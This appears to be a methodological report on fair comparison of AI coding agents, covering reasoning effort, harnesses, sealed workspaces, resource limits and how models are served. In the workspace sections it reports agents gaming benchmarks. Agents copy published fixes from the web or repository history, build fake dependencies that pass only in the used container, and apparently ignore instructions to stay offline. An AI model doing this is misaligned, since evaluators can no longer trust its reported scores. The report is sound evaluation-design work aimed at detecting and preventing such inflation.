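The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an earlier comparison of agents across many benchmarks, found that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of its runs. Newer studies are more favourable to high effort, but their results are mixed.

In Sun and colleagues' tests, the highest setting was best for nearly every model on mathematics and science questions. On Terminal-Bench and on a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, it came first or tied for first for only five of the eight models. Kimi K3 passed 80.9% of the Terminal-Bench tasks at the high setting and 73.0% at max. The time limit was the same at both settings, so some of the drop may come from running out of time.

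At its highest setting, each of the eight models also failed some Terminal-Bench tasks that it had solved at its lowest. This is weaker evidence against high effort than it seems, because an agent can fail a task it solved earlier even when rerun at the same setting. When Sun and colleagues examined four runs per setting on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance.

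In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history could contain the fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol was much more likely to look it up at high effort. It read the fix on 16% of the 44 tasks at low effort and on 75% at xhigh, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model scored 59.1% at both settings, so much of the apparent benefit of higher effort had probably come from reading the fix.

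Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Bench the Weights*, tested effort under a tight time limit. Their agents had 25 minutes to repair a neural network after another agent had planted bugs in its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The score is the share of lost performance that the repair recovers. The table shows five of the seven models tested, with two trials on each of nine problems in nearly every cell:

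| Model | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49% | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 33% | 37% | 31% | 25% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26% | 32% | 35% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28% | 23% | 29% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12% | 12% | 20% | 24% |

Only Sonnet improves fairly steadily as effort increases, probably because it worked longer at the higher settings. It stopped after 7 to 10 minutes at low and medium, and after 15 to 18 minutes at high and xhigh. Sol's dip at medium has no obvious explanation and may be noise. Opus scored 18% in one run at medium and 28% in another, a larger difference than between any two of its effort levels. Neon's result depends heavily on the time limit, since giving it two hours at xhigh raised its recovery from 25% to 83%. The lower settings might not keep their lead if they also had two hours.

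Raising reasoning effort can have different effects even on two models from one developer. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents had ten hours and one GPU to train a small language model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 15.5 at low effort, 19.7 at medium and 17.2 at high. It used almost twice as many tokens at high as at medium, and Rank and colleagues suggest that compacting its history more often hurt the score. They didn't test this explanation, and the 2.5-point drop from medium to high is no larger than the standard deviation between runs at medium. GPT-5.3 Codex's score rose from 13.8 at medium to 17.8 at high, but it used 2.8 times as many tokens.

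### Effort and the harness

The same change in effort can help an agent in one harness and hurt it in another. When Liu and Han turned thinking off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11.1 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose by 2.2 and 3.4 points in the other two harnesses. The two gains are small enough to be chance. The loss is less likely to be, although it would amount to only five tasks on a set of 45. With thinking on, mini-SWE-agent was the model's best harness on both of their task sets, and changes of this size would make it the worst.

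Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, found a similar interaction with a closed model. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 83 bugs to repair at three effort levels, with one attempt per bug:

| Harness | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 56.6% | 61.4% | 69.9% |
| Codex | 57.8% | 67.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | 62.7% | 68.7% | 67.5% |

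Claude Code leads mini-SWE-agent by 7 points at medium effort and trails it by 2 at high. From medium to high, Sol's score drops by only three tasks in Codex and one in Claude Code, so it may not be getting worse there. Its 11-task gain from low to high in mini-SWE-agent is more convincing. Shi and colleagues limited each reply to 8,192 output tokens, which could have held back the high setting. When Sol instead had to write a test that exposes the bug, it did best at high effort in all three harnesses.

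These interactions mean that a tester can't find a model's best effort level in one harness and assume that it also applies in another.

### Four ways to match effort

A tester can give both models the same label, leave each at its default, use each model's best setting, or equalize tokens or cost. The choice can reverse a result, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 show on Sun and colleagues' 44 corrected SWE-Bench Pro tasks:

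| Rule | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label (high) | 61.4% | 52.3% | Sol by 9.1 points |
| Defaults (medium for Sol, high for Kimi) | 56.8% | 52.3% | Sol by 4.5 points |
| Best tested setting (high for Sol, max for Kimi) | 61.4% | 70.5% | Kimi by 9.1 points |

The leads are only two to four tasks, so they aren't good evidence about which model is stronger. But someone who saw only one row could easily have thought the question was more settled than it is.

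Running every agent at the same effort label is easy and leaves no room to pick a flattering setting, but equal labels don't mean equal reasoning, and some models lack the label. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) handles this well by stating that it matched only the names of the settings and doesn't assume equal computation. It ran Claude Code and Codex at "high" on a task where agents repeatedly improve a program that identifies Quran verses in transcripts. In the first study, Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments in each run, while Codex made between 16 and 30. Some of that difference could come from what each developer means by "high".

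A variant of this rule is to run every model at its highest setting, as Faro and colleagues do for their main ranking. Gemini 4 Neon scores 28% there and ranks eighth of 19 models. It scores 37% at medium, which would have ranked fourth if the other models had stayed at their highest settings.

Running each model at its default setting shows what customers get if they change nothing, which is suitable for comparing products. It is less suitable for comparing models, because a developer may choose a default to reduce cost or waiting time and can change it later. Gao and colleagues used defaults in EmbodiedLab, so the three closed models ran at medium, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash ran at high. The closed models succeeded on 26 to 41% of tasks and the open ones on 0 to 9%. The open models' setting was labelled higher and they wrote more output, so too little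 reasoning probably doesn't explain their lower success rates. Raising the closed models to high might widen the gap or have no effect.

**Comparing models at their best settings** comes closest to measuring what each can do, but it requires many runs and ignores cost. It is also unfair if the tester leaves out one model's expensive settings. Sun and colleagues skipped the max setting for the closed models because of its price, but ran it for the open ones. Sol's best score might therefore be higher than the 61.4% in the table.

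**Equal tokens or cost.** Matching models on tokens or cost removes the need to match their effort labels and shows which performs better for the same resources. Equal cost is usually better, since a token from a small model takes less computation than one from a large model. But cost depends on prices and caching, and a model may have no setting that matches another model's cost. On Shi and colleagues' repair tasks, Sol cost $0.37 per trial at medium effort and $0.92 at high. To match a model that costs $0.60 per trial, the tester could run a random 59% of the tasks at medium and the rest at high. Sol averaged 65.9% at medium and 67.1% at high, so the mixture should score about 66.4%.

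The best way to compare models is to run each one at several settings and plot score against cost. As with budgets, a lead that holds across the whole range doesn't depend on the rule for choosing settings. A tester who can afford only one setting per model should choose it using practice tasks and publish its cost.

### Choosing the best setting without inflating the score

Suppose an agent has four effort settings, and each would average 60% over many runs, but a single run typically lands about 3 points above or below that. The tester runs each setting once and gets 58%, 63%, 60% and 59%. Reporting 63% as the agent's best score adds 3 points that come entirely from luck. An equally good rival that is run only once would score 60% on average, so the tester would have found a difference that isn't real.

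The inflation grows with the number of settings. If single runs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of several equally good settings will on average exceed the true score by this much:

| Settings tried | Average inflation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 3 | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |

A closed model with five settings would therefore gain about 1.8 points on an open model that can only turn thinking on or off. When some settings really are better than others, the inflation is usually smaller but doesn't disappear.

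Testers should choose the reasoning-effort setting on separate tasks, fix it, and then count only its runs on the test tasks towards the final score. If no separate tasks are available, they can split the benchmark in half, choose a setting on each half and score it on the other. Rerunning only the winning setting on the same tasks removes the effect of a lucky first run, but the setting may still suit those tasks unusually well.

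Faro and colleagues' check on Gemini 4 Neon comes close to this method. They found that medium was best on nine problems, then ran it on the other 33. Its average recovery was 37% on the first nine and 37% over all 42, so it must have done about as well on the new problems. Medium's advantage over xhigh therefore doesn't seem to be due to chance alone. But medium was ahead only in average recovery, since xhigh fully or mostly repaired the network in 24 of 84 trials, compared with medium's 22.

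Changing the setting after a failure can inflate a score even more. Sun and colleagues tested a policy that starts each task at the lowest reasoning effort and retries at the highest if a correctness check fails. On Terminal-Bench, it raised Kimi K3's score from 73.0% at max effort to 84.3%. They report that the policy matched or beat the highest setting for every model and benchmark. If both scores come from the same runs, the policy cannot score lower, because it solves every task that either setting solves. The method can save money when a user has a reliable test. In a benchmark comparison, though, it gives the agent a second attempt whenever the first fails the check, so the other agent needs the same opportunity.

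## Workspaces: starting files, machines and network access

An agent's workspace can contain the answer to its task. Blocking access to published solutions has lowered some agents' scores by as much as 21 points and left others almost unchanged. Differences in memory or installed programs usually affect scores less, though they can change which of two models with close scores ranks higher.

### What a workspace template fixes

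A workspace template is a specification from which the tester builds an identical new workspace for every trial. It covers eight things:

| Part | What the template specifies |
|---|---|
| Container image | The operating system and the project's files, by exact version |
| Processor and memory | The amount reserved for each trial and the limit at which the system stops it |
| Installed packages | Compilers, runtimes, libraries and any programs a harness relies on |
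| Starter code | An existing project, a prepared template or an empty folder |
| Instruction files | Notes on conventions or procedures for the agent to read |
| Repository history | Which commits (saved versions of the project) the agent can read |
| Network rules | Which addresses are reachable during setup, work and grading |
| Clean state | No files, settings or caches left over from another trial |

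The clean state includes the harness. Liu and Han gave Claude Code a new configuration directory for every trial, so nothing saved in one trial carried over to the next.

Starter code differs widely between benchmarks, and even within a single benchmark. *GameXpert-Bench* has 97 tasks in which the agent gets a written brief and an empty folder. In its repair tasks, the agent gets a finished game with 19 to 27 planted bugs. In a third group, the agent gets a playable game and improves it over six requests, each time continuing from its own previous version. Agents therefore start from the same files only on the first request. An agent that damages its game on the second request has a harder third task than one that doesn't, so only the results of whole sessions are comparable.

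Even a workspace that starts as an empty folder needs a template, because the container determines which programming languages are installed and whether the agent can download a game engine.

Starting from nothing also tests a different skill from extending existing code. In *ScaffBench*, Elkamali (2026) had agents set up web projects, either with a generator that writes the starting files or by writing every file themselves. Nine models tried the simplest project. All nine produced a working project with the generator, but three failed without it. One of the three specified a package version that doesn't exist. This is weak evidence, because the generator is Elkamali's own product and almost every combination ran only once. Bugs in the generator also caused ten failures in the study's other tests. Elkamali excluded those runs, but a tester who didn't read the logs would have blamed the models.

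### Looking up the published fix

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that a project's maintainers fixed long ago, so an agent with web access can often copy the fix from GitHub. Agents with the same access differ in how often they do this. Before Liu and Han cut off the network, they searched their agents' tool calls for signs that the agent had retrieved the fix. They found such signs in 312 of 439 trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, and in 4 of 445 with Claude models. In 310 of those 312 trials, the agent then edited a file. Among the scored DeepSeek and Qwen trials, 96% of those with signs of retrieval passed, compared with 71% of those in which the agent never used the network.

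To see how this inflates one side's score, suppose two models would each solve 71% of the tasks without help. If the first looks up the fix as often as the DeepSeek and Qwen models did, and passes 96% of those trials, its score rises to about 89%. If the second looks it up as rarely as the Claude models did, its score stays at about 71%. The scores then differ by about 18 points, even though the models are equally good and work under the same network rules.

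The real inflation could be larger or smaller, because the trials that fetched the fix weren't a random sample. The lookup added more than 25 points if agents searched mainly when they were stuck, since those tasks were harder than average, but less if the fixes that were easiest to find were for easy bugs. Liu and Han discarded every pass rate from the runs with web access.

They also report moving the offline rule from the prompt to the network, which suggests that earlier agents were told not to use the web. If so, the audit partly measured which models obey such instructions. A tester who wants offline results should enforce the rule at the network level, where agents can't ignore it.

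In this audit, web access favoured the open-weight models, but it can also favour closed ones. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports tests by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and some of its own models. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort, on SWE-Bench Pro. It judged that the agent had found the fix on the web in 57% of them and in the project's history in 9%. When Cursor removed the history and restricted network access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point.

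On a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, sealing the workspace changed the ranking:

| Model and effort | Open workspace | Sealed workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer 2.5 goes from 3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to more than 4 behind, and Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from 15 points to 6. Losing legitimate help, such as online documentation, could explain part of these drops, but it probably isn't the main cause, since Opus 4.6 lost the same access and scored about the same as before.

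How often a model looks up fixes also depends on the setup. Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5 and found that it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 trials. Jain notes that telling a model to work without stopping led to more attempts to find the answer. A tester therefore can't use one study to predict which side will benefit in another.

While revising SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model, which they don't name, had copied the published solution word for word on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks with solutions of its own. The other 114 are almost 16% of the benchmark's original 731 tasks.

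Some of the 114 lost passes may be due to chance, since any second run loses a few tasks that the first one passed. But a separate repair of the same benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, suggests that chance plays a small part. Dan and colleagues report that blocking leaks there turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. Other losses among the 114 may come from defective tasks. The original tests sometimes required details the instructions never mentioned, so copying was almost the only way to pass.

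The 237 passes that held up also matter, because an agent that copies a fix may be able to write one. Counting every copied solution as a failure would therefore be too harsh. Rerunning the agent in a sealed workspace gives a fairer score.

### Sealing the workspace

**Repository history.** A copied repository normally includes every commit, so a benchmark can set the files back to the date of the bug and still leave the later fix in the history. Agents find it, as Sun and colleagues saw when they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort. Benchmark maintainers can delete only the later commits or, as Jain describes, replace the whole history with a single commit and restore the original for grading. The first method keeps the older commits, which developers use to find out why code was written a certain way, but it is easier to get wrong because a leftover branch or tag can still lead to the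 fix.

Installed software can also reveal that a fix exists. In one of Cursor's tasks, the agent had to repair an old bug in jq, a data-processing program, but the container had a newer version of jq installed. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug with that version, concluded that someone had already fixed it, and became more inclined to search for the fix.

**Network rules.** Blocking a list of known websites is risky because copies of the answer turn up in unexpected places. One of Cursor's agents found a mirror of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and the solution. It is safer to block everything except what the task needs. While the agent works, Dan and colleagues let it reach only the model's address. They open the network for setup and again for grading, when some tasks have to download files.

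Liu and Han also allow a server with installable packages, and Cursor allows package registries. This is closer to normal development, but it can leak the fix again if the registry carries a later release of the project that includes it. The tester should block those releases or install the needed packages in advance.

Some web-search tools run on the provider's computers, so the container's network rules don't affect them. Dan and colleagues disabled these tools separately. Otherwise, an agent with built-in search could still look up the fix while one that relies on the container's connection could not.

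**Grading in a fresh container.** The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests in the container the agent had just used, so any change the agent made there, even to software outside the project, could affect the grade. Dan and colleagues found cases where Gemini, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight Inkling couldn't download a missing dependency and made a fake one instead. The agents' work passed in the used container but failed in a fresh one, because the submitted patch didn't include the fake. A fake inside the patch would be present in the fresh container too, so the team also inspects the patches.

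Resetting files before grading can also prevent correct solutions from failing. Under the old procedure, 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed because the agent had edited a data file that the hidden tests also needed to change, so the grader couldn't apply its tests. The new grader restores such files before applying the tests.

Before running any agent, the tester should confirm that the reference solution passes every task and that an empty patch fails every task. SWE-Bench Pro V2 meets both conditions.

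### Processors and memory

The agent's commands run in a container with its own processor and memory limits, separate from the server that runs the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how these limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of processor power and memory for each task. Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard's. Its system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns.

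Anthropic then ran the same Claude model and harness under six resource limits, including these three:

| Limit | Trials lost to infrastructure errors | Pass rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No detectable change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended amount prevented many crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashing trials would have failed anyway. Above three times, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the pass rate rose by almost 4, so the extra resources must have helped the agent solve tasks it had previously failed without crashing.

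The memory limit can favour one model's way of working over another's. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing several large data-analysis libraries. This works with more memory, but under a tight limit they run out before writing any of the solution. Other models write the calculation with Python's standard library and stay within the limit.

The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times as much memory. Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models, so there is no good measurement of whether tight limits favour closed or open-weight models. A tester can avoid the issue by using the same limits for both, which Arjmandi's comparison of harnesses did not do.

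Gorinova and colleagues also cite a study by the AI company AI21 of more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs. They say it found that container allocations materially change pass rates, but they don't report the size of the effect. Anthropic's measurements are therefore more useful for deciding how closely to match two machines.

The machine that grades the work also needs fixed settings, including a limit on parallel workers. Dan and colleagues found that when a testing tool chose its own number of workers, it sometimes started as many as 128 for a small test file and then crashed. They limited it to four workers on 239 tasks.

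Anthropic recommends reserving a set amount of resources for each trial and placing the cutoff higher, so that a brief spike in use doesn't end the trial. The cutoff should be close enough to the reserved amount that scores at the two levels are indistinguishable. On Terminal-Bench, a cutoff at three times the recommended amount was close enough, but other benchmarks need their own test. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

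Some tasks may not run on a tester's machines. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. Suppose a model passes 70% of 477 tasks, or 334. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would pass. To compare two models fairly, the tester should score them only on the tasks that ran properly for both.

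### Faults that affect only one harness

A workspace can work well with one harness and badly with another, so an identical container doesn't guarantee equal conditions. For example, when OpenCode ran without the ripgrep search program, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower on the hard tasks, though most of that loss was probably chance. In Liu and Han's other runs without ripgrep, the same model lost only about 2 points on the larger task set, Qwen3.8-27B gained about 2 there, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained about 4 on the hard tasks. The models could also search through the shell.

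The mismatched Node version in Dan and colleagues' harness study crashed the grader in 13 trials, all in Pi or OpenCode and none in mini-SWE-agent. That is about 0.3% of the trials in those two harnesses, too few to affect most comparisons. This part of the study graded each solution in the container the agent had used, where the incompatible component was still present. Grading in a fresh container would probably have prevented most of the crashes.

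Pi and OpenCode wouldn't install on some of the benchmark's older container images, so Dan and colleagues added the missing system packages and used the repaired images for all three harnesses. Counting those tasks as failures would have made mini-SWE-agent look better by comparison, even though it had solved no more tasks. Running a trivial task with every harness on every image would reveal such faults before the real trials.

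### How much guidance to provide

The best evidence on written guidance comes from brain-image analysis, where agents write code and operate scientific software. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 56 tasks, both with and without an analysis protocol that listed the tools, steps and settings. The goal, data and required outputs were the same in both conditions. Scores run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit.

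| | With protocol | Without protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 0.994 | 0.949 |
| Best open-weight model | 0.845 | 0.658 |
| Gap | 0.149 | 0.291 |

Removing the protocol almost doubled the gap between the best closed and best open-weight models. All 19 models did worse without it, but the closed ones lost an average of 0.09 and the open-weight ones 0.38. Planning seems to have been the main difficulty, since the three best open-weight models lost an average of 0.61 on tasks with several steps and only 0.14 on tasks that needed a single tool.

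With the protocol, the best closed model fully solved 55 of the 56 tasks, so the tasks could barely measure how much better it was. A detailed template can hide a real difference between models by making tasks too easy for the stronger one.

The size of the gap doesn't apply to open-weight models in general. Those in the study were fairly small models run on local machines, the largest with 122 billion parameters, and the harness was built on Anthropic's agent software. Each model ran only once per condition. The grader compared each result with a fixed reference, so it could reject a sound alternative, and such rejections are probably more common when agents choose their own methods. *GameXpert-Bench* provides some support from ordinary programming, where the models' repair scores also differed sharply when the task didn't disclose all the bugs.

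Guidance can hide a real difference between agents or remove an irrelevant one, depending on what users would normally provide. A laboratory with a written protocol should compare scores from runs where the agents were given one, while a researcher who wants the agent to plan the analysis should compare scores from runs without one.

Other details, such as the .app rule missing from the vuls task, belong in the instructions for every user. Dan and colleagues sensibly require the instructions to state any behaviour that the hidden tests check, but not how the reference solution produces it. By the same reasoning, a template should state facts the agent can't work out, such as a required version number, and leave out steps that a competent developer would plan.

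Many projects keep instructions for coding agents in a file that the harness loads automatically. Codex looks for AGENTS.md, while Claude Code usually uses CLAUDE.md. A tester should put the same text where each harness will find it, then check the logs to confirm that the model received it.

Whoever writes the guidance should not have seen the benchmark tasks. Zhong and colleagues had five models turn their attempts at 28 tasks into reusable instruction files, then tested the files on the same tasks and on 28 new ones. Scores rose by 0.071 to 0.250 on the original tasks, but the change on the new tasks ranged from a loss of 0.024 to a gain of 0.131. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.726 to 0.976 on the original tasks and fell slightly on the new ones. Each test was run only once, so the small changes could be chance, but a file based on attempts at the benchmark tasks can clearly make an agent look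 better than it would be on other work.

An agent's score can also depend on which model wrote its instruction file. GLM-4.7-Flash scored 0.363 on the new tasks with instructions it had written itself and 0.452 with instructions written by Claude Opus 4.8. If each agent uses its own instructions, the comparison includes its ability to write them. Giving both agents the same instructions removes that difference.

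If resources allow, a tester should run both models with and without the guidance and report both gaps. This also shows whether better instructions could make up for a weaker model. In Zhong and colleagues' study, the best open-weight model scored 0.845 with the protocol, higher than the weakest closed model without it (0.810) but well below the best one (0.949).

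## How the model is served

Two agents with the same open weights, harness, budget and workspace can still behave like different models if the weights are served differently. Whoever hosts the model has to load the weights into an inference program, choose a numerical precision, build the prompts and interpret the output. A closed model's developer makes these choices once for everyone, but each host of an open-weight model makes them separately, and a mistake can make the model look much weaker than it is.

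### From weights to a tool call

The harness sends the server a list of messages and a list of tools. The server uses a prompt template to turn both into one text, with special markers showing where each message begins and ends. The model continues this text. A parser then looks for tool calls in the model's output and passes any it finds to the harness, which runs the tools.

| Condition | Possible fault | Effect on an agent |
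|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | The host rounds the weights more coarsely than the developer did | More errors in long reasoning and code |
| Prompt template | A marker is missing or a message is garbled | The model writes plain text instead of acting |
| Tool-call parser | The parser misses a valid call | The tool never runs |
| Context length | The host offers a shorter window | The harness compacts early, or the trial ends |
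| Sampling defaults | The server adds settings the developer didn't intend | Loops, or unlikely words in code |
| Reply limit | The reply ends during the reasoning | An empty reply with no tool call |
| Earlier reasoning | The history leaves it out | The model has to work out its plan again |

Even rare parser faults matter in a long trial, because Codex treats a reply without a tool call as a sign that the agent has finished. If the parser misses 1% of calls at random, an agent that needs 100 steps has a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of completing them all. If it misses 0.1%, the chance is 90%. If a harness asks the model to try again, a missed call uses up a step but doesn't end the trial.

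### Numerical precision

Developers have traditionally stored each weight as a 16-bit number. Hosts often quantize the weights, rounding them to 8 or 4 bits, to save memory and serve the model faster.

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints serving OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, where an endpoint is one host's version of the model with its own precision and settings. The best and worst endpoints were 4.8 points apart on a composite of nine tests, 5.7 points apart on a set of short programming problems, and 9.5 points apart on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. (The abstract gives the AIME gap as 12.5 points, but the scores in the paper's table run from 41.5% to 51.0%.) These are not coding-agent tasks, so the gaps could be larger or smaller when an agent repairs a real project.

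Precision seems to explain most of the AIME gap. The six endpoints sold as 8-bit or "Turbo" versions averaged 9.0 points below the 13 that ran at 16 bits. However, even the best endpoint scored surprisingly low. According to Mavrin, the smaller gpt-oss-20b scores 72.1% on the same contest at medium effort without tools. A low effort setting or a tight reply limit may have lowered every endpoint's score in Token Arena, and the gaps might change with higher effort or a looser limit.

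Each model should be served at the precision in which its developer released it, rather than at 16 bits for every model, because more bits don't always make a copy more faithful. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking* page describes that model as natively 4-bit, and the weights of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are mostly a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers.

### Templates and tool-call parsers

The clearest measurements on tool calling come from vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which tested Kimi K2, an older Moonshot model, with 4,000 requests on version 0.11 of the vLLM inference program. The model made 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service and 1,301 on a faster version of that service. The two Moonshot results differed by only 15 calls, so normal variation couldn't explain the much lower count on vLLM.

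The author found three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. This caused most of the failures.
- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it to a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
- The parser expected every call to have an identifier in Moonshot's format. If the history contained identifiers from another system, the model sometimes imitated them, and the parser discarded the whole call.

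After Moonshot corrected the template, successful calls rose to about 1,000. Another 318 calls still failed validation, many of them apparently because the model had called tools that the current request didn't offer. Moonshot's service had no such failures, because it prevents the model from generating calls to tools that aren't offered. The service also rewrites old identifiers before passing them to the model, and neither feature comes with the downloadable weights.

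Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, show how such faults can produce a score of zero. They sent the same kind of tool request to four inference programs. Ollama rejected it for the small models Phi-3 and Gemma-3 before either model ran, but the same weights ran in llama.cpp. vLLM rejected tool requests until the tester turned on two launch options. SGLang accepted the requests but returned the tool calls as ordinary text unless the tester had chosen a parser.

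Tang and Zheng's harness recorded each rejected request as a reply without a tool call, so a simple count would give Phi-3 and Gemma-3 a valid-call rate of 0%. When they described the tools in the prompt text instead, every reply from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 contained a valid call, although the model often stopped responding after the first one. Text alone worked less well for Llama-3.2, which produced valid calls in 82% of its turns when it received the tools both ways and in 44% when it received them only as text. These averages are rough because each comes from eight trials, but the rejections were the same every time.

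Forcing the model to write valid calls is also only a partial solution. With that restriction, all nine local models produced a valid call on every single-step test, but the weaker ones could no longer stop. One had taken 869 turns when Tang and Zheng cut it off.

Newer models still need careful server setup. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, comes without a standard template file, and vLLM's setup guide for it specifies separate options for building prompts, extracting reasoning and parsing tool calls. A server with the wrong options could fail in any of the ways above.

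### Inference software and its defaults

Changing the inference program can change the score even when the precision and the prompt template stay the same. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five small and mid-sized open-weight models in five inference programs and a reference implementation, on the same hardware. The largest gap was 16.6 points, for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, which scored 78.5% on grade-school mathematics in the reference implementation and 61.9% in Ollama.

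They then corrected suspected causes one at a time. For this model, the scores changed as follows:

| Correction | Test | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off Ollama's default repetition penalty | Mathematics | +11.7 points |
| Remove a start-of-text marker added by Ollama | Mathematics | +7.4 points |
| Remove the same marker added by LMDeploy | Mathematics | +4.7 points |
| Turn off Ollama's reuse of earlier computation | Science | +3.5 points |
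| Make LMDeploy break ties between words consistently | Science | −3.5 points |

The first three corrections fix mistakes in the setup. Once LMDeploy's extra marker is removed, every program except Ollama scores within 0.3 points of the reference on mathematics. The last two corrections affect only tiny rounding differences or the choice between equally likely words, and such changes help about as often as they hurt. The science test has 198 questions, so 3.5 points is seven questions.

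On a benchmark of programming problems, the scores of the best and worst serving programs differed by 2.6 to 5.7 points, depending on the model. Ollama came last with four of the five models. Its repetition penalty may be part of the reason, because it discourages words that have already appeared, and code has to repeat variable names and brackets. Pape and colleagues didn't test that explanation on code, and none of their tests used a coding agent.

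Wrong sampling settings also cause trouble on commercial hosts. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that such settings explained a significant portion of the strange benchmark scores users had sent in. Moonshot's service now enforces values for two settings: temperature, which controls how random the output is, at 1.0, and top-p, which excludes the least likely words, at 0.95. When a harness sends no sampling settings, as in Liu and Han's study, the server's defaults apply.

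A reply limit can do even more damage. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 256 tokens per answer with reasoning turned on. The reasoning used up the whole limit, and the model scored 8.4% on a mathematics test. With reasoning off and 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.2%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasons by default, so a server with a small limit can return an empty reply, which makes the model look broken.

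How much text a model can use reliably also depends on its host. In Token Arena, the longest input at which gpt-oss-120B answered at least 90% of long-text questions correctly ranged from 90,000 to 130,000 tokens across hosts. If a harness compacts the history at 120,000 tokens, the model could already be missing earlier details on the weaker hosts.

### Reasoning between steps

In an agent loop, the model's reasoning at one step may contain the plan for the next. Some harnesses or servers remove this reasoning from the history to save tokens. The history then shows the model's earlier actions without the reasons for them, which could lead the model to repeat a search or abandon a half-finished change.

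When Kimi runs in thinking mode, Moonshot's service checks that the harness has sent back the earlier reasoning, but the company doesn't report how many points the model loses if it is missing. Liu and Han inferred from token counts that Claude Code kept the reasoning of GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which added about 82 tokens to the history at each step with GLM and 187 with DeepSeek. Keeping the reasoning therefore takes fairly few tokens, but some models may expect the history without it, so a tester should follow the developer's instructions for each model.

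This is harder to check with closed models because developers usually withhold the full reasoning. OpenAI can return it in encrypted form for the harness to send back with the next request. A tester can confirm that the harness sends it back, but can't read it.

### Model names and closed services

A developer can change the weights behind a model name on its service while the tester's code stays the same. This affects both closed models and open ones reached through an API. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records that the name deepseek-v4-flash referred to three models within five months: a preview in April, a retrained version from July 31, and V4.1-Flash, which has a different architecture, from September 10.

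*DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that, at maximum effort, the July version scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with 40 for the preview.

By Liu and Han's counts on their 45 hard tasks, a tester who ran mini-SWE-agent before September 10 and OpenCode afterwards, using the same model name, would have recorded 22 passes for mini-SWE-agent and 27 for OpenCode. The tester would probably have credited OpenCode with a five-task lead, although OpenCode trails by three when both harnesses use V4-Flash. Liu and Han avoided this mistake by treating the replacement as a separate model.

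DeepSeek also updated the weights behind the newer name, deepseek-flash, on October 17. The model's reported score rose from 74.2% to 77.0% on DeepSWE and from 31.2% to 42.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. DeepSeek names the harness only for the later Terminal-Bench result, so some of that gain may come from a different setup. In its release notice for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek had also announced that it would send requests for the separate V4-Pro model to V4.1-Flash from September 14, but it dropped that plan after users objected.

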